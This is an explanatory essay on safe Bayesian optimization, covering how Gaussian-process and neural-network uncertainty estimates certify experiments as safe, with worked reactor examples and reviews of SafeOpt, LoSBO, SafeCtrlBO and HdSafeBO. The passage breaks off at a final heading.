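# Neural-network uncertainty estimates as safety certifiers for high-dimensional experiments

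## What does it mean to certify an experiment as safe?

Safe optimization is the search for the best setting of a system when some settings would do harm and nobody knows in advance which ones. For example, a chemist wants a higher yield from a reactor that must not overheat. A clinician wants a stimulation pattern that helps an injured patient move again without causing pain. The only way to learn what a setting does is to try it, so the search itself can cause harm.

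The standard remedy is to check each proposed experiment with a statistical model before running it. The model predicts a safety margin and estimates how far off that prediction could be, and the experimenter goes ahead only if the margin still holds at the pessimistic end of that range. The model has nearly always been a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the common choice. Gaussian processes work best when an experiment has only a few adjustable numbers. Molecules and lab protocols have far more, and neural networks are the natural models for them. Whether a network's uncertainty estimate can replace a Gaussian process's depends on what "certified safe" means, and people use the term in several different ways.

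### The problem and the rule

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, write the problem as

$$\max_x f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad q(x) \ge 0.$$

Here x is a list of numbers describing an experiment, and the objective f(x) is whatever the experimenter wants more of, such as yield. The constraint function q(x) is the safety margin. For a reactor with a limit of 150 °C, q could be 150 minus the peak temperature. A run that peaks at 130 °C then has a margin of 20, and a run that peaks at 155 °C has a margin of −5 and is unsafe. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) gives an example from robotics, where q can be the smallest distance to an obstacle along the robot's path. Nobody has a formula for f or q, but each experiment returns one reading of each, usually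 with noise.

Methods of this family also begin from a seed set of experiments known to be safe, since otherwise the first trial might be unsafe. The seed set can be as small as one unremarkable setting that somebody has already run.

Safe optimization has the same mathematical form as ordinary constrained optimization. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) points out that they differ in whether the constraint applies during the search. Ordinary constrained optimization requires only the final answer to satisfy the constraint, so violations along the way matter little. In safe optimization, every experiment must satisfy it, because a violation could crash a robot or injure a patient.

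This is why a certifier has to rule on each experiment before anyone runs it. A certifier consists of a model of q and a rule that turns the model's output into a yes or a no. The usual rule takes the predicted margin μ(x), subtracts β times the estimated standard deviation σ(x), and approves the experiment if this lower confidence bound is at least zero:

$$\mu(x) - \beta\,\sigma(x) \ge 0.$$

The safe set consists of the seed set and the experiments that pass. The model and the data so far determine which experiments are in the set, but whether they are actually safe depends on q. An unsafe experiment that passes is called a false approval.

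### What a Gaussian process computes

A Gaussian process treats the values of q at any finite list of experiments as jointly Gaussian. Its kernel k(x, x′) sets the covariance between the values at two experiments, which in plain terms is how much a reading at one tells about the other. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel. With a prior standard deviation of 1 it is

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

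which equals 1 for identical experiments and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length-scale ℓ sets how fast it falls. A short length-scale amounts to a belief that q can change a lot between neighbouring settings. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned two gains of a quadrotor's controller, each over a range 0.7 wide, and chose a length-scale of 0.05 because they expected changes of 0.05 to 0.1 to alter the performance greatly.

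Suppose the experimenter has run t experiments and collected their readings of q in a vector z. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean and variance at a new experiment x are

$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+s^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{z},$$

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+s^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x).$$

The matrix **K** holds the kernel values between all pairs of past experiments, the vector **k**(x) holds those between x and each past experiment, s² is the variance of the measurement noise, and **I** is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of past readings in which, roughly speaking, the experiments most similar to x get the most weight. The variance is the prior variance at x minus the reduction due to the past experiments.

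The second formula does not contain the readings z, so as long as the kernel stays fixed, σ depends on where the experimenter has measured, not on the results. An alarming temperature reading lowers μ nearby, but it narrows the interval there by exactly as much as a reassuring one would.

σ measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and which more experiments would reduce. Measurement noise is different, because a thermometer that fluctuates by a degree will still do so after a thousand runs. A certifier needs the epistemic part because a model that had learned only the size of the noise would give the same narrow interval to a setting close to the data and to one far from any data.

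Neither formula gives a value for β, the number of standard deviations of pessimism, and much of the theory of safe optimization is about how large β has to be.

### One reading, worked through

Let x be the reactor's feed rate in millilitres per minute, and measure q in units of ten degrees. The prior mean is 0 and the prior standard deviation is 1, so before collecting any data, the chemist expects the peak temperature at every feed rate to be at the limit, give or take ten degrees. The length-scale is 1 and β is 2. The chemist runs the reactor at 5 ml/min and gets one noise-free reading of q = 2, which means the temperature peaked twenty degrees below the limit.

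At a distance r from that reading the two formulas shrink to

$$\mu = 2e^{-r^2/2}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{1-e^{-r^2}}.$$

The rule requires μ ≥ 2σ. Squaring both sides gives e^(−r²) ≥ 1 − e^(−r²), so e^(−r²) ≥ ½ and r ≤ √(ln 2) ≈ 0.83. The certifier therefore approves exactly the feed rates between 4.17 and 5.83 ml/min.

| Distance from the reading | Predicted margin μ | Standard deviation σ | Lower bound μ − 2σ | Verdict |
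|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | approve |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.47 | 0.82 | approve |
| 0.83 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.00 | approve, just |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.80 | −0.38 | refuse |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | −1.98 | refuse |

At distance 1, the certifier rejects the experiment even though the best guess is still twelve degrees below the limit. Far from the data, the lower bound falls to −2 and stays there. The Gaussian process is attractive as a certifier because it goes back to rejecting experiments in unexplored regions, and any replacement would have to do the same.

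For a reading m and length-scale ℓ, the same algebra gives a certified radius of ℓ√(ln(1 + m²/β²)). Raising β from 2 to 3 cuts the radius to 0.61. Doubling the length-scale while keeping β at 2 doubles the radius to 1.67 without any new measurements, so much of any verdict comes from assumptions the chemist made before the first run.

### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turned this kind of verdict into a search procedure called SafeOpt. It uses one function as both the reward and the safety measure, so the reward must never fall below a threshold. Berkenkamp and colleagues separated the two, because a controller with high gains can follow its path closely and still overshoot its limits. The reactor example is easier to follow with separate functions.

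In each round, SafeOpt computes an interval for f and one for q at every candidate experiment, then uses these intervals to build the safe set. Within that set it identifies two groups. The potential maximizers are the settings that could still be the best, because the upper bound on their yield is at least as high as the best lower bound anywhere in the safe set. For example, if some safe feed rate has a lower bound of 60 per cent, a feed rate with an upper bound of 55 per cent is excluded. The expanders are settings where a favourable measurement of q would add at least one new setting to the safe set, and they tend to lie near its edge. SafeOpt runs the experiment with the widest interval in either group, updates the model and repeats the process.

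In the example, the search would probably test the upper edge of the safe set, 5.83 ml/min, early on. If the reading there is again 2, that edge moves to about 6.62 ml/min. The search moves through the safe set in steps like this, each depending on the one before.

The original rule for the safe set differs slightly from the lower-bound test. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, a known limit on how fast the function can change with distance. A new setting qualifies if the lower bound of some setting already in the safe set, minus L times the distance between the two settings, stays above the threshold. Sui and colleagues also give a variant that tests the new setting's own lower bound, but it has a weaker limit on how long the search takes. Berkenkamp and colleagues use only that variant, because they consider a kernel easier to specify than a Lipschitz constant. They prove that it keeps the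 safety guarantee but find it hard to prove that the search still explores everything it could.

The theorem of Sui and colleagues assumes a finite list of possible experiments, a non-empty seed set of safe experiments, a known L, bounded noise with zero mean, and a function whose RKHS norm stays below a known number B. Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every experiment in the run is safe and, after some finite number of experiments, the setting that SafeOpt recommends is within ε of the best that the search could safely reach. The user picks the failure probability δ. The number of experiments grows with the size of the safely reachable region and with the inverse square of ε.

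SafeOpt may miss the best setting overall because it searches only settings that are safely reachable. If the reactor also runs well at 9 ml/min but overheats everywhere between 7 and 8, SafeOpt will not find the second window without breaking its safety rule. No method that requires safety at every step and learns only from nearby readings can do better, so Sui and colleagues measure success against the reachable optimum rather than the global one.

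The RKHS norm needs a word, because the safety half of the theorem hangs on it. The functions that fit a kernel are weighted sums of kernel bumps, q(x) = Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ), and the squared norm of such a function is Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). Tall or rapidly wiggling functions need large weights and have large norms. A bound B on the norm yields a valid β. In the form that Berkenkamp and colleagues use, adapted from later work than Sui's, it is

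$$\beta_t = B + 4s\sqrt{\gamma + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)},$$

where γ is the most information that the noisy readings taken before round t could carry about the function under the model. For B = 2, noise s = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.05 this comes to about 3.5, and the certified radius around a single reading of 2 shrinks from 0.83 to roughly half a unit. The multiplier in the 2015 paper is the square root of 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ), with B there a bound on the squared norm. At the same γ and δ and ten experiments it exceeds 600 standard deviations, at which hardly anything beyond the seed set could pass. Practitioners have mostly set β to 2 or 3 by hand, which gives up the theorem.

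With noise-free readings the formula reduces to β = B. Setting β to 2 in the reactor example therefore means assuming that the norm of q is at most 2. For this kernel, that implies a margin of at most twenty degrees in either direction at any feed rate, so the first reading is already at the limit. The second reading contradicts the assumption, because any function that equals 2 at both 5 and 5.83 ml/min has a norm of at least 2.16. These readings happened to show that B was too small, but other readings might not, and Zhang and colleagues remark that B is hard to set in practice.

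The procedure behaves as intended when the model suits the function. Sui and colleagues tested it on existing film ratings, with the average rating as the threshold, and on recorded muscle responses of rats with spinal injuries, where each electrode configuration has four coordinates. In both tests, a standard Gaussian-process search without a safety rule soon chose unsafe options. SafeOpt very rarely recommended a film rated below the threshold. Berkenkamp and colleagues flew a real quadrotor for 30 trials with β = 2, and no trial fell below the safety threshold.

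### Three promises under one name

SafeOpt's promise is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no experiment in the whole run is unsafe. It rests on a uniform bound: the true q must lie inside the interval at every candidate and in every round at once,

$$\Pr\big[\,|q(x)-\mu_t(x)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x)\ \text{ for all } x \text{ and all } t\,\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

Fiedler and colleagues explain why the posterior variance does not provide this guarantee by itself. It describes the uncertainty at one point at a time, whereas the search can select, from all the points, one where the model is wrong. The two approaches also differ in what they treat as random. In a Gaussian process, the function q is itself random, as if the reactor had been drawn from a large collection of imaginary reactors. In the SafeOpt theorem, the reactor is fixed, q is unknown, and chance enters only through the noise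 in the readings. Moving from the first kind of probability statement to the second requires the RKHS norm and the larger β.

A weaker promise caps the share of violations. Over T experiments it requires

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big(q(x_t)<0\big) \le \alpha,$$

or, when the readings are noisy, that this inequality hold with probability at least 1 − δ. With α = 0.1 and 50 runs, five overheated batches are within the terms. Zhang and colleagues set SafeOpt's promise beside this one as the special case α = 0. They show that a user who accepts some α above zero can have the guarantee without assuming anything about the shape of q. That is a good trade for cell cultures that cost a day's work each. It is a poor one if a single violation burns down the laboratory, because the cap limits how many violations occur and is silent on how bad they are.

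A guarantee about coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the predicted intervals, is weaker still for this purpose. If the Gaussian-process model is right, an interval of ±β standard deviations contains the true value at a given point with probability 2F(β) − 1, where F is the standard normal distribution function. This probability is 95.4 per cent for β = 2. Zhang and colleagues stress that the model is generally wrong to some degree, in which case the probability is not guaranteed.

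Even correct coverage for each trial gives little assurance about a whole run. With β = 2, the true margin falls below the interval 2.3 per cent of the time. If an experimenter makes 50 trials right at the edge of the safe set, where any such miss is a violation, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe trial is about two in three. The chance will usually be lower in real searches, because they also run trials well inside the edge and errors at neighbouring points are correlated, but it can't be calculated from the interval's 95 per cent coverage alone. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that a constant β roughly limits the chance of failure in each iteration, not over the whole run.

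Average coverage also doesn't show where the misses fall. Suppose coverage is 95 per cent across 1,000 candidates and the certifier approves 50 of them. All 50 approved candidates could be misses, and coverage would still be 95 per cent. This matters for neural networks because most published tests of their uncertainty estimates report some form of average coverage or calibration, and a reader can easily mistake a good score for the kind of guarantee that SafeOpt provides.

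### Only the lower end can do harm

The true margin can fall above or below the interval. If it falls above, the reactor runs cooler than predicted, and at worst the certifier rejects some safe experiments. A false approval occurs only when the true margin is negative but the lower bound is zero or higher. An experiment whose true margin falls below the interval can still be safe, for example if the lower bound is 0.5 and the true margin is 0.3.

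A safety verdict therefore needs a one-sided guarantee, which requires a smaller margin than a two-sided one. For a Gaussian value, 95 per cent confidence that it lies inside an interval requires β = 1.96, but the same confidence that it lies above a lower bound requires only 1.64. In the reactor example, the smaller β increases the certified radius from 0.84 to 0.95. Needing only a one-sided guarantee also changes what counts as a good uncertainty estimate. A model whose upper bounds are far too high is still a good certifier if its lower bounds are well calibrated. A model with excellent two-sided coverage can be a bad certifier if most of its misses are values that fall below the lower bound.

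SafeOpt uses the upper bound of q to find expanders, so an error in that bound can waste trials or stall progress. Such an error cannot by itself make an unsafe experiment pass.

### Experiments with many dimensions

Proposals to let AI systems design experiments have made the question of replacing the Gaussian process more pressing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) describes a "Scientist AI", a system that explains data, predicts the results of actions and proposes informative experiments, without pursuing goals of its own. Because there are too many possible experiments to enumerate, a trained generator would sample them and a guardrail would screen out the dangerous ones. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) presents a later version of the idea, in which the guardrail withholds an answer when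 the predicted risk of harm from giving it exceeds the risk from staying silent by more than a set threshold. Such a guardrail is a certifier that uses a predicted probability of harm instead of a lower bound on a margin.

A candidate in a high-dimensional experiment is specified by many choices, rather than by a single number such as a feed rate. A protocol of twelve steps, each with a temperature, a duration and a concentration, is a point in 36 dimensions. A peptide of 30 amino acids, each chosen from 20 options, can be any of about 10³⁹ molecules. The synthetic test in the SafeOpt paper used a grid of 50 by 50 settings, and the algorithm computed an interval for all 2,500 in each round. With 50 values per dimension, the twelve-step protocol would have about 10⁶¹ settings, far too many to compute an interval for each.

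## How reliable is the Gaussian-process certificate, and how far does it scale?

Before asking how well a Gaussian process handles 36 dimensions, we should check how good its certificate is in one. SafeOpt's theorem does not cover hand-picked values of β, but Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation that chose β any other way. They tested how much safety is lost as a result.

### Why the proof needs a limit on the norm

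If the readings are free of noise, the error of the posterior mean obeys

$$|q(x)-\mu(x)| \le \lVert q\rVert\,\sigma(x),$$

where ‖q‖ is the RKHS norm of q. The argument is short. A function that fits the kernel satisfies q(x) = ⟨q, k(x,·)⟩, where the brackets stand for the inner product behind the norm. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of past readings, Σ wᵢ q(xᵢ). The error is therefore the inner product of q with the function k(x,·) − Σ wᵢ k(xᵢ,·), and it cannot exceed the product of their two norms. The norm of the second function works out at exactly σ(x).

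σ(x) is the largest error that a function of norm 1 can produce at x. A function of norm 10 can produce an error ten times as large, so a certifier that subtracts only 2σ may approve a reactor setting that is far too hot. Noise adds a second term to β, the multiplier on σ, but β still depends on the norm.

A certifier needs an upper bound on the norm, which is hard to find. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, reviewed the known formulas for the norm and concluded that engineers cannot at present derive such a bound from what they know about their plant. Some formulas confirm that rapid oscillation makes the norm large, but they do not turn "the temperature never jumps" into a number. Others build the norm up from the function's values at more and more points, which gives only lower bounds, as when the two readings in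 the reactor example showed that the norm was at least 2.16. As long as safety rests on an upper bound, nobody can be sure that SafeOpt is safe in practice.

Researchers also pick β by hand because the older formulas for it carry very large constants or contain γ, the information-gain term, which is awkward to compute. Fiedler and colleagues used a newer formula whose corresponding term can be computed from the readings. This leaves no good reason to hand-pick anything except the limit B on the norm.

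### What happened when the limit was wrong

Their test functions had one input and an RKHS norm of exactly 10. The Gaussian process had the correct kernel, so the main possible source of error was β. In the first test, they used 100 functions and drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy readings from each. For each set, they checked whether the function stayed within the ±2σ band over the whole interval. On average, a function left the band in 2,727 of its 10,000 sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, which suggests that some functions almost never left the band and others left it most of the time.

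When a function leaves the band, it does no harm unless the search runs an experiment there. So they also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 experiments per run. Where β came from the theorem, the failure probability was guaranteed to be at most 1 per cent. The last column of the table gives results for their own method, LoSBO.

| | β fixed at 2 | Limit B = 2.5 | Limit B = 10 (correct) | Limit B = 20 | LoSBO |
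|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unsafe experiment | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, for the worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that never started | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% | 0.018% |
| Final performance | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% | 90.90% |

Performance here means how far the recommended setting got from the safety threshold towards the best possible value. With the norm bound B set to 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, the failure rate averaged over all functions is still below the guaranteed 1 per cent. But SafeOpt's guarantee applies to each function separately, and a chemist running one reactor faces only one function. On the worst function, more than one run in eight included an unsafe experiment.

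The correct limit removed every violation, but it also stopped nearly a third of the runs at the start, because the lower bound was so pessimistic that no experiment beyond the seed set passed. Doubling the limit stopped two thirds of the runs. An experimenter who does not know the norm therefore can't simply choose a high limit.

These tests are severe for β = 2 because a function of norm 10 can reach ten prior standard deviations. A user who rescaled the kernel to fit the readings would probably see fewer violations. The 30 safe quadrotor flights that Berkenkamp and colleagues made with β = 2 are also evidence in its favor. Fiedler and colleagues accept that SafeOpt has worked in real applications, but they interpret it as behaving cautiously without guaranteeing safety. Rescaling also requires readings, and a hard safety requirement applies from the first one.

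A wrong kernel also causes violations. When Fiedler and colleagues gave the Gaussian process a length-scale four times too long, SafeOpt ran unsafe experiments even with the correct norm. They report that 12.57 per cent of runs were unsafe overall, but only 9.43 per cent for the worst function. An average cannot exceed the worst case, so one of the two figures must be wrong, though both are far above 1 per cent.

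### A limit on the slope instead

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, takes the safety decision away from the Gaussian process. It needs only the Lipschitz constant L from SafeOpt's original rule and a number E that the measurement error never exceeds. After a reading y at x, it approves a new setting x′ if

$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge 0,$$

where d is the distance between the two settings. The proof takes one line. The true margin at x is at least y − E, and on the way to x′ it can fall by at most L times the distance.

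Suppose the chemist knows from the heat balance that the peak temperature changes by at most 20 degrees for each ml/min change in feed rate, and that the thermometer is never wrong by more than one degree. In units of ten degrees, L is 2 and E is 0.1. A reading of 2 at 5 ml/min certifies every feed rate within (2 − 0.1)/2 = 0.95 ml/min of 5. If both bounds and the seed set are right, these feed rates are certain to be safe.

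LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which approved experiment to run next. A poor kernel or a poor β can slow the search but can't make it unsafe, so users can tune both freely. In the tests, LoSBO with β = 2 had no safety violations and the best final performance. However, there is no proof that LoSBO will explore everything it safely could.

The comparison is too favourable to LoSBO in one respect, because Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the test function itself and added 10 per cent, which no chemist can do with an unknown reactor. Estimating L during the search doesn't solve the problem, because the experiments needed for the estimate must already be safe. But LoSBO does offer an assumption that an engineer can argue for or against using physics or a good simulation.

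That advantage shrinks for molecules. If swapping one amino acid can turn a harmless peptide into a toxic one, a valid L has to allow for a jump of that size at every swap, so a reading certifies the tested peptide but none of its neighbours.

### What dimension does

The earlier calculation, with a single reading of 2, a length-scale of 1 and β = 2, also works for experiments with more than one setting. With two settings, the certifier approves a disc of radius 0.83 around the reading, with three a ball of the same radius, and so on. In this example, each setting ranges from −2 to 2, and the reading is at the centre.

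| Number of settings | Share of the range that one reading certifies | Candidates in a grid with 50 values per setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 125,000 |
| 6 | 0.0004 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 20 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 9.5 × 10³³ |

For the twelve-step protocol with 36 settings, the share is about 4 × 10⁻³². The radius is always 0.83, so a change spread evenly over 20 settings can move each by only 0.19.

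The table overstates the problem for a search that starts in the right direction. A corner of the 20-dimensional cube is 8.9 units from the centre, so a search could reach it in about a dozen steps if every reading along the way were as good as the first. The difficulty comes from the number of directions to try, which grows rapidly with dimension.

SafeOpt also needs a list of candidates to find its expanders, which Fiedler and colleagues regard as impractical above about three dimensions. Their variant LoS-GP-UCB avoids the list because LoSBO's safe set is a union of balls around past experiments, and an ordinary gradient method can search inside each ball. They tested it on functions with two, six and ten inputs and compared it only with random search. As the number of inputs grows, each ball still shrinks relative to the whole space, like the one in the table.

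The number of past experiments also limits how far the method scales. Computing μ and σ requires solving equations with a matrix that has one row and one column per experiment, and the work grows with the cube of that number, so ten times the data takes a thousand times the computation. The work is negligible for a laboratory with 50 runs but substantial for a company with half a million old assay results.

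Dimension also affects β through γ. With a kernel scaled to a prior variance of 1, γ after t readings can't exceed ½ t ln(1 + 1/s²). In two dimensions, γ soon falls well short of this ceiling because new readings land near old ones and are partly redundant. In 20 dimensions, 100 experiments can be so far apart that each is nearly independent of the rest, and γ gets close to its ceiling of 231 (for noise s = 0.1). This raises β to about 8.1, compared with 3.5 for γ = 10. The radius of the ball around an isolated reading of 2 then drops to 0.24, which in 20 dimensions reduces the ball's volume by a factor of about 50 billion.

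Bounds on the speed of the search deteriorate in a similar way. *Local Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (Jing, Fan and colleagues, 2026) cites a bound for one standard constrained method that scales as (log K)^((d+1)/2)/√K after K experiments in d dimensions. Ignoring constants, this expression falls below 1 after about 90 experiments in two dimensions, but only after about 10⁴¹ in 20 dimensions. A guarantee that requires 10⁴¹ experiments is of no practical use to a chemist, although real searches often do much better than such bounds guarantee.

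### Additive kernels

One way to handle more settings is to assume that they act more or less separately. An additive kernel treats q as a sum of functions that each depend on one setting, with optional terms for pairs or larger groups.

This assumption lets the certifier approve experiments that differ much more from the tested one. In an example with 20 settings, the kernel is the average of 20 one-dimensional squared-exponential kernels, one per setting. After the reading of 2, with β = 2 as before, the certifier approves any experiment whose kernel value with the tested one is at least 0.71. An experiment that differs in five settings, by any amount, still has a kernel value of at least 0.75, so it passes. Under the ordinary kernel, an experiment would fail if even one setting differed by more than 0.83.

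The extra reach comes entirely from the assumption. With this kernel, each setting's contribution to the margin has a prior standard deviation of only 0.22, or about two degrees. If the coolant flow alone can raise the temperature by thirty degrees, the certifier will approve experiments that overheat the reactor.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SafeCtrlBO, a method built on such kernels and intended for roughly 6 to 20 coupled settings. It also replaces SafeOpt's search for expanders with a simpler rule, which is to run the most uncertain experiment on the edge of the safe set during the expansion phase. On test functions with two, six and ten inputs, SafeCtrlBO and the other safe methods had no violations in 100 runs each. An unconstrained search broke the limits 1,009, 3,820 and 12,557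 times, or in about 7, 19 and 63 per cent of its experiments, so even the ten-input problem gave the safe methods many violations to avoid. However, Wang and colleagues chose SafeCtrlBO's own settings by hand.

Their hardware test gave more mixed results. They tuned the six gains of an electric motor's controller in five runs of 100 trials, with thresholds on tracking performance, steady-state error and the energy of the control signal. SafeCtrlBO found the best controller, with a performance score of 28.8, compared with 23.7 for the runner-up and 11.7 at the start. But it violated thresholds 39 times. One baseline derived from SafeOpt also had 39 violations, and another had 61. Three baselines that search along one line at a time had between one and five violations, but they monitored only the performance threshold.

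Wang and colleagues point out that most of these violations concerned performance, where a miss means a sluggish motor, and that no trial breached the energy limit that protects the hardware. This is more reassuring about the motor than about the certifier, because the certifier applied the same rule to all three thresholds and was wrong about 8 times per 100 trials.

The motor test also didn't use the low-order assumption. Its kernel included every interaction up to all six gains together, and Wang and colleagues say that the theoretical advantage weakens in that case. With only low-order terms, γ grows with the size of the largest group of interacting settings instead of the total number of settings. But the number of experiments after which their theorem guarantees that the safe set is fully explored is still a product over all dimensions. For six settings with a range of 4, amplitude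 and length-scale 1 and a target uncertainty of 0.5, that number is 64 million. The hardware runs had 100 experiments, although the theorem's number is a sufficient one and may be far more than necessary.

### Embeddings

Some methods instead assume that only a few combinations of the settings matter. An embedding maps each experiment to a shorter list of numbers, and the Gaussian process works on that list. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) uses such an embedding in HdSafeBO, which reaches the highest number of dimensions of any method in this section.

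HdSafeBO changes the meaning of approval as well. It approves an experiment if the *upper* confidence bound is at least zero:

$$\mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x) \ge 0.$$

After the single reading in the reactor example, this rule approves every feed rate, since μ is positive everywhere. Greater uncertainty now makes an experiment more likely to be approved. Wei and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that each approved experiment is safe, but with the β = 2 that they use throughout, the bound is only 2.3 per cent. They argue that experts have usually narrowed the options beforehand, so many are safe even under random search. A second safeguard restricts the search to a box around the best safe experiment so far and shrinks the box after repeated failures.

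The synthetic test of HdSafeBO had 1,000 inputs, of which 40 mattered, and used an embedding with 50 dimensions. SafeOpt could not expand its seed set. Over 100 runs, 81 per cent of HdSafeBO's experiments were safe, against 77 or 78 per cent for five other methods. The safety threshold was 0.75 below the average of the random safety function. If that function had a standard deviation of 1, a random guess would be safe about 77 per cent of the time. On that assumption, the five other methods did no better than chance, and HdSafeBO did slightly better.

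HdSafeBO tuned 3,575 parameters, reduced to 325, to make a simulated hand with 55 muscles turn a bottle upright without dropping it hard. The baselines made no progress in the full space, and in the same reduced space they sampled more unsafe settings than HdSafeBO. Changing β from 0 to 16 made little difference to the results, which suggests that the confidence bound was not the main reason for HdSafeBO's performance. Switching off the safety rule, however, led to more unsafe choices early in the search.

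Wei and colleagues also used HdSafeBO to adjust spinal-cord stimulation in a paraplegic patient. Over a month it recommended 441 of 504 trials. Three of those 441, under 1 per cent, counted as unsafe because they caused large leg movements, though without pain or injury. That is a good clinical result, but it doesn't show how much of the safety came from the certifier. Therapists supervised every trial, the search began from 132 earlier trials and considered only configurations in line with clinical experience, and no other algorithm treated the patient for comparison.

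The proof also assumes that the embedding preserves distances exactly. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which past data varied most, does this only if protocols don't differ in any relevant way along the directions it discards. If past protocols all used the same stirring speed, the method drops stirring speed, and a new protocol that differs only in stirring speed looks identical to an old one. For the stimulation task, Wei and colleagues trained a neural network to preserve distances approximately. Its distances correlated with the original ones at 0.97, compared with 0.89 for a standard network of the same type. They name imperfect embeddings as a possible cause of unsafe behaviour and advise checking how well distances are preserved before the search starts.

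Jing and colleagues add that boxes of this kind can shrink too early when a tight constraint blocks progress. Their own local method handles up to 100 variables, and its convergence rate depends only polynomially on dimension. It achieves this by learning from experiments that violate the constraints, so it cannot serve as a safe optimizer.

### Kernels for molecules and sequences

A Gaussian process compares its inputs through a kernel, which can work on two molecules directly, so the inputs don't have to be lists of numbers. *Linear-scaling kernels for protein sequences and small molecules outperform deep learning* (Parkinson and Wang, 2023) provides such kernels in a software library called xGPR. One kernel compares two protein sequences by cutting each into all its overlapping fragments of, say, nine amino acids and adding up the similarities between every fragment of one and every fragment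 of the other.

Their library also removes the cubic cost. It turns each input x into a list z(x) of M random features, chosen so that

$$k(x,x') \approx z(x)^{\top} z(x').$$

The Gaussian process then becomes a linear regression with M weights, and the computation needed to fit it grows in proportion to the number of readings. Parkinson and Wang fitted more than 400,000 data points in under seven minutes, using less than 1.5 gigabytes of memory. The kernel matrix of an exact Gaussian process would have taken 1.3 terabytes. On their graphics card, the exact version ran out of memory at 21,000 points.

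In the reported results on 17 benchmarks, accuracy is highly competitive with deep learning, and uncertainty estimates are better calibrated than those of several neural-network methods. The benchmarks test prediction without a safety rule, so they don't measure the rate of false approvals.

There is some reason to distrust the approximation in a certifier. With a finite number of random features, small spurious similarities remain between very different inputs, whereas an exact squared-exponential kernel would make them practically zero. A regression with M weights also has only M unknowns, so once a very large data set has determined most of them, σ can become small in places where nobody has measured anything. More features reduce the problem, and a user can check for it by computing σ for molecules plainly unlike the training data.

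Choosing this kernel also means assuming that peptides with many fragments in common are similarly toxic. A peptide of 30 amino acids contains 22 overlapping fragments of length nine. Swapping one amino acid in the middle changes nine of them and leaves 13 untouched, so the kernel gives the two peptides a high similarity. If toxicity to cells depends on that one position, a test that finds the first peptide safe will help to approve the second even if the second is toxic.

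### Features learned by a network

Deep kernel learning tries to avoid this by letting a neural network decide what counts as similar. The network turns an experiment x into a list of features φ(x), and the Gaussian process applies an ordinary kernel to the features:

$$k_{\text{deep}}(x,x') = k\big(\varphi(x),\varphi(x')\big).$$

In the full version, the network and the kernel learn together from the same readings. A simpler version takes φ from a network already trained on other data. Parkinson and Wang found that the simpler version often improved predictions. In one test, they trained xGPR on learned features of 1,115 single-mutation variants of a fluorescent protein. Ranking the remaining variants by xGPR's upper confidence bounds gave a correlation of 0.80 with measured brightness, compared with 0.78 for an exact Gaussian process in earlier work.

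That result is impressive for so few examples, but it concerns upper bounds and brightness, and a safety certifier's reliability depends on its lower bounds.

The typical failure of learned features is feature collapse, in which the network maps clearly different inputs to the same or nearly the same features. Suppose the network was trained only on reactor runs that used one solvent. Nothing in that training required it to keep information about the solvent, so it can give a run with a new, more reactive solvent the same features as a run already tested. The kernel value between the two runs is then 1. If the tested run gave a noise-free reading of 2, the formulas give μ = 2 and σ = 0 for the new run, so its lower bound is also 2.

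No choice of β helps here, because β multiplies a standard deviation of zero. The certifier would approve the new solvent whether β was 2 or 200. With an ordinary kernel, a cautious user can at least widen the safety margin by increasing β.

One remedy is to force the network to keep different inputs apart, as Wei and colleagues did approximately with their embedding, but a network that preserves every distance in 20 dimensions leaves the ball in the table just as tiny. The features help only if they ignore some differences between inputs, and this is safe only if those differences are harmless. A data set can't show whether they are harmless if its inputs never differed in those ways.

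Joint training also complicates the proofs. The standard theorem fixes the kernel in advance and bounds the norm of q relative to that kernel. If the kernel changes with each batch of readings, the norm changes too, and a bound that held for one batch may fail for the next. Refitting a length-scale after each experiment causes the same problem to a lesser degree.

### Is scale still a reason to leave Gaussian processes?

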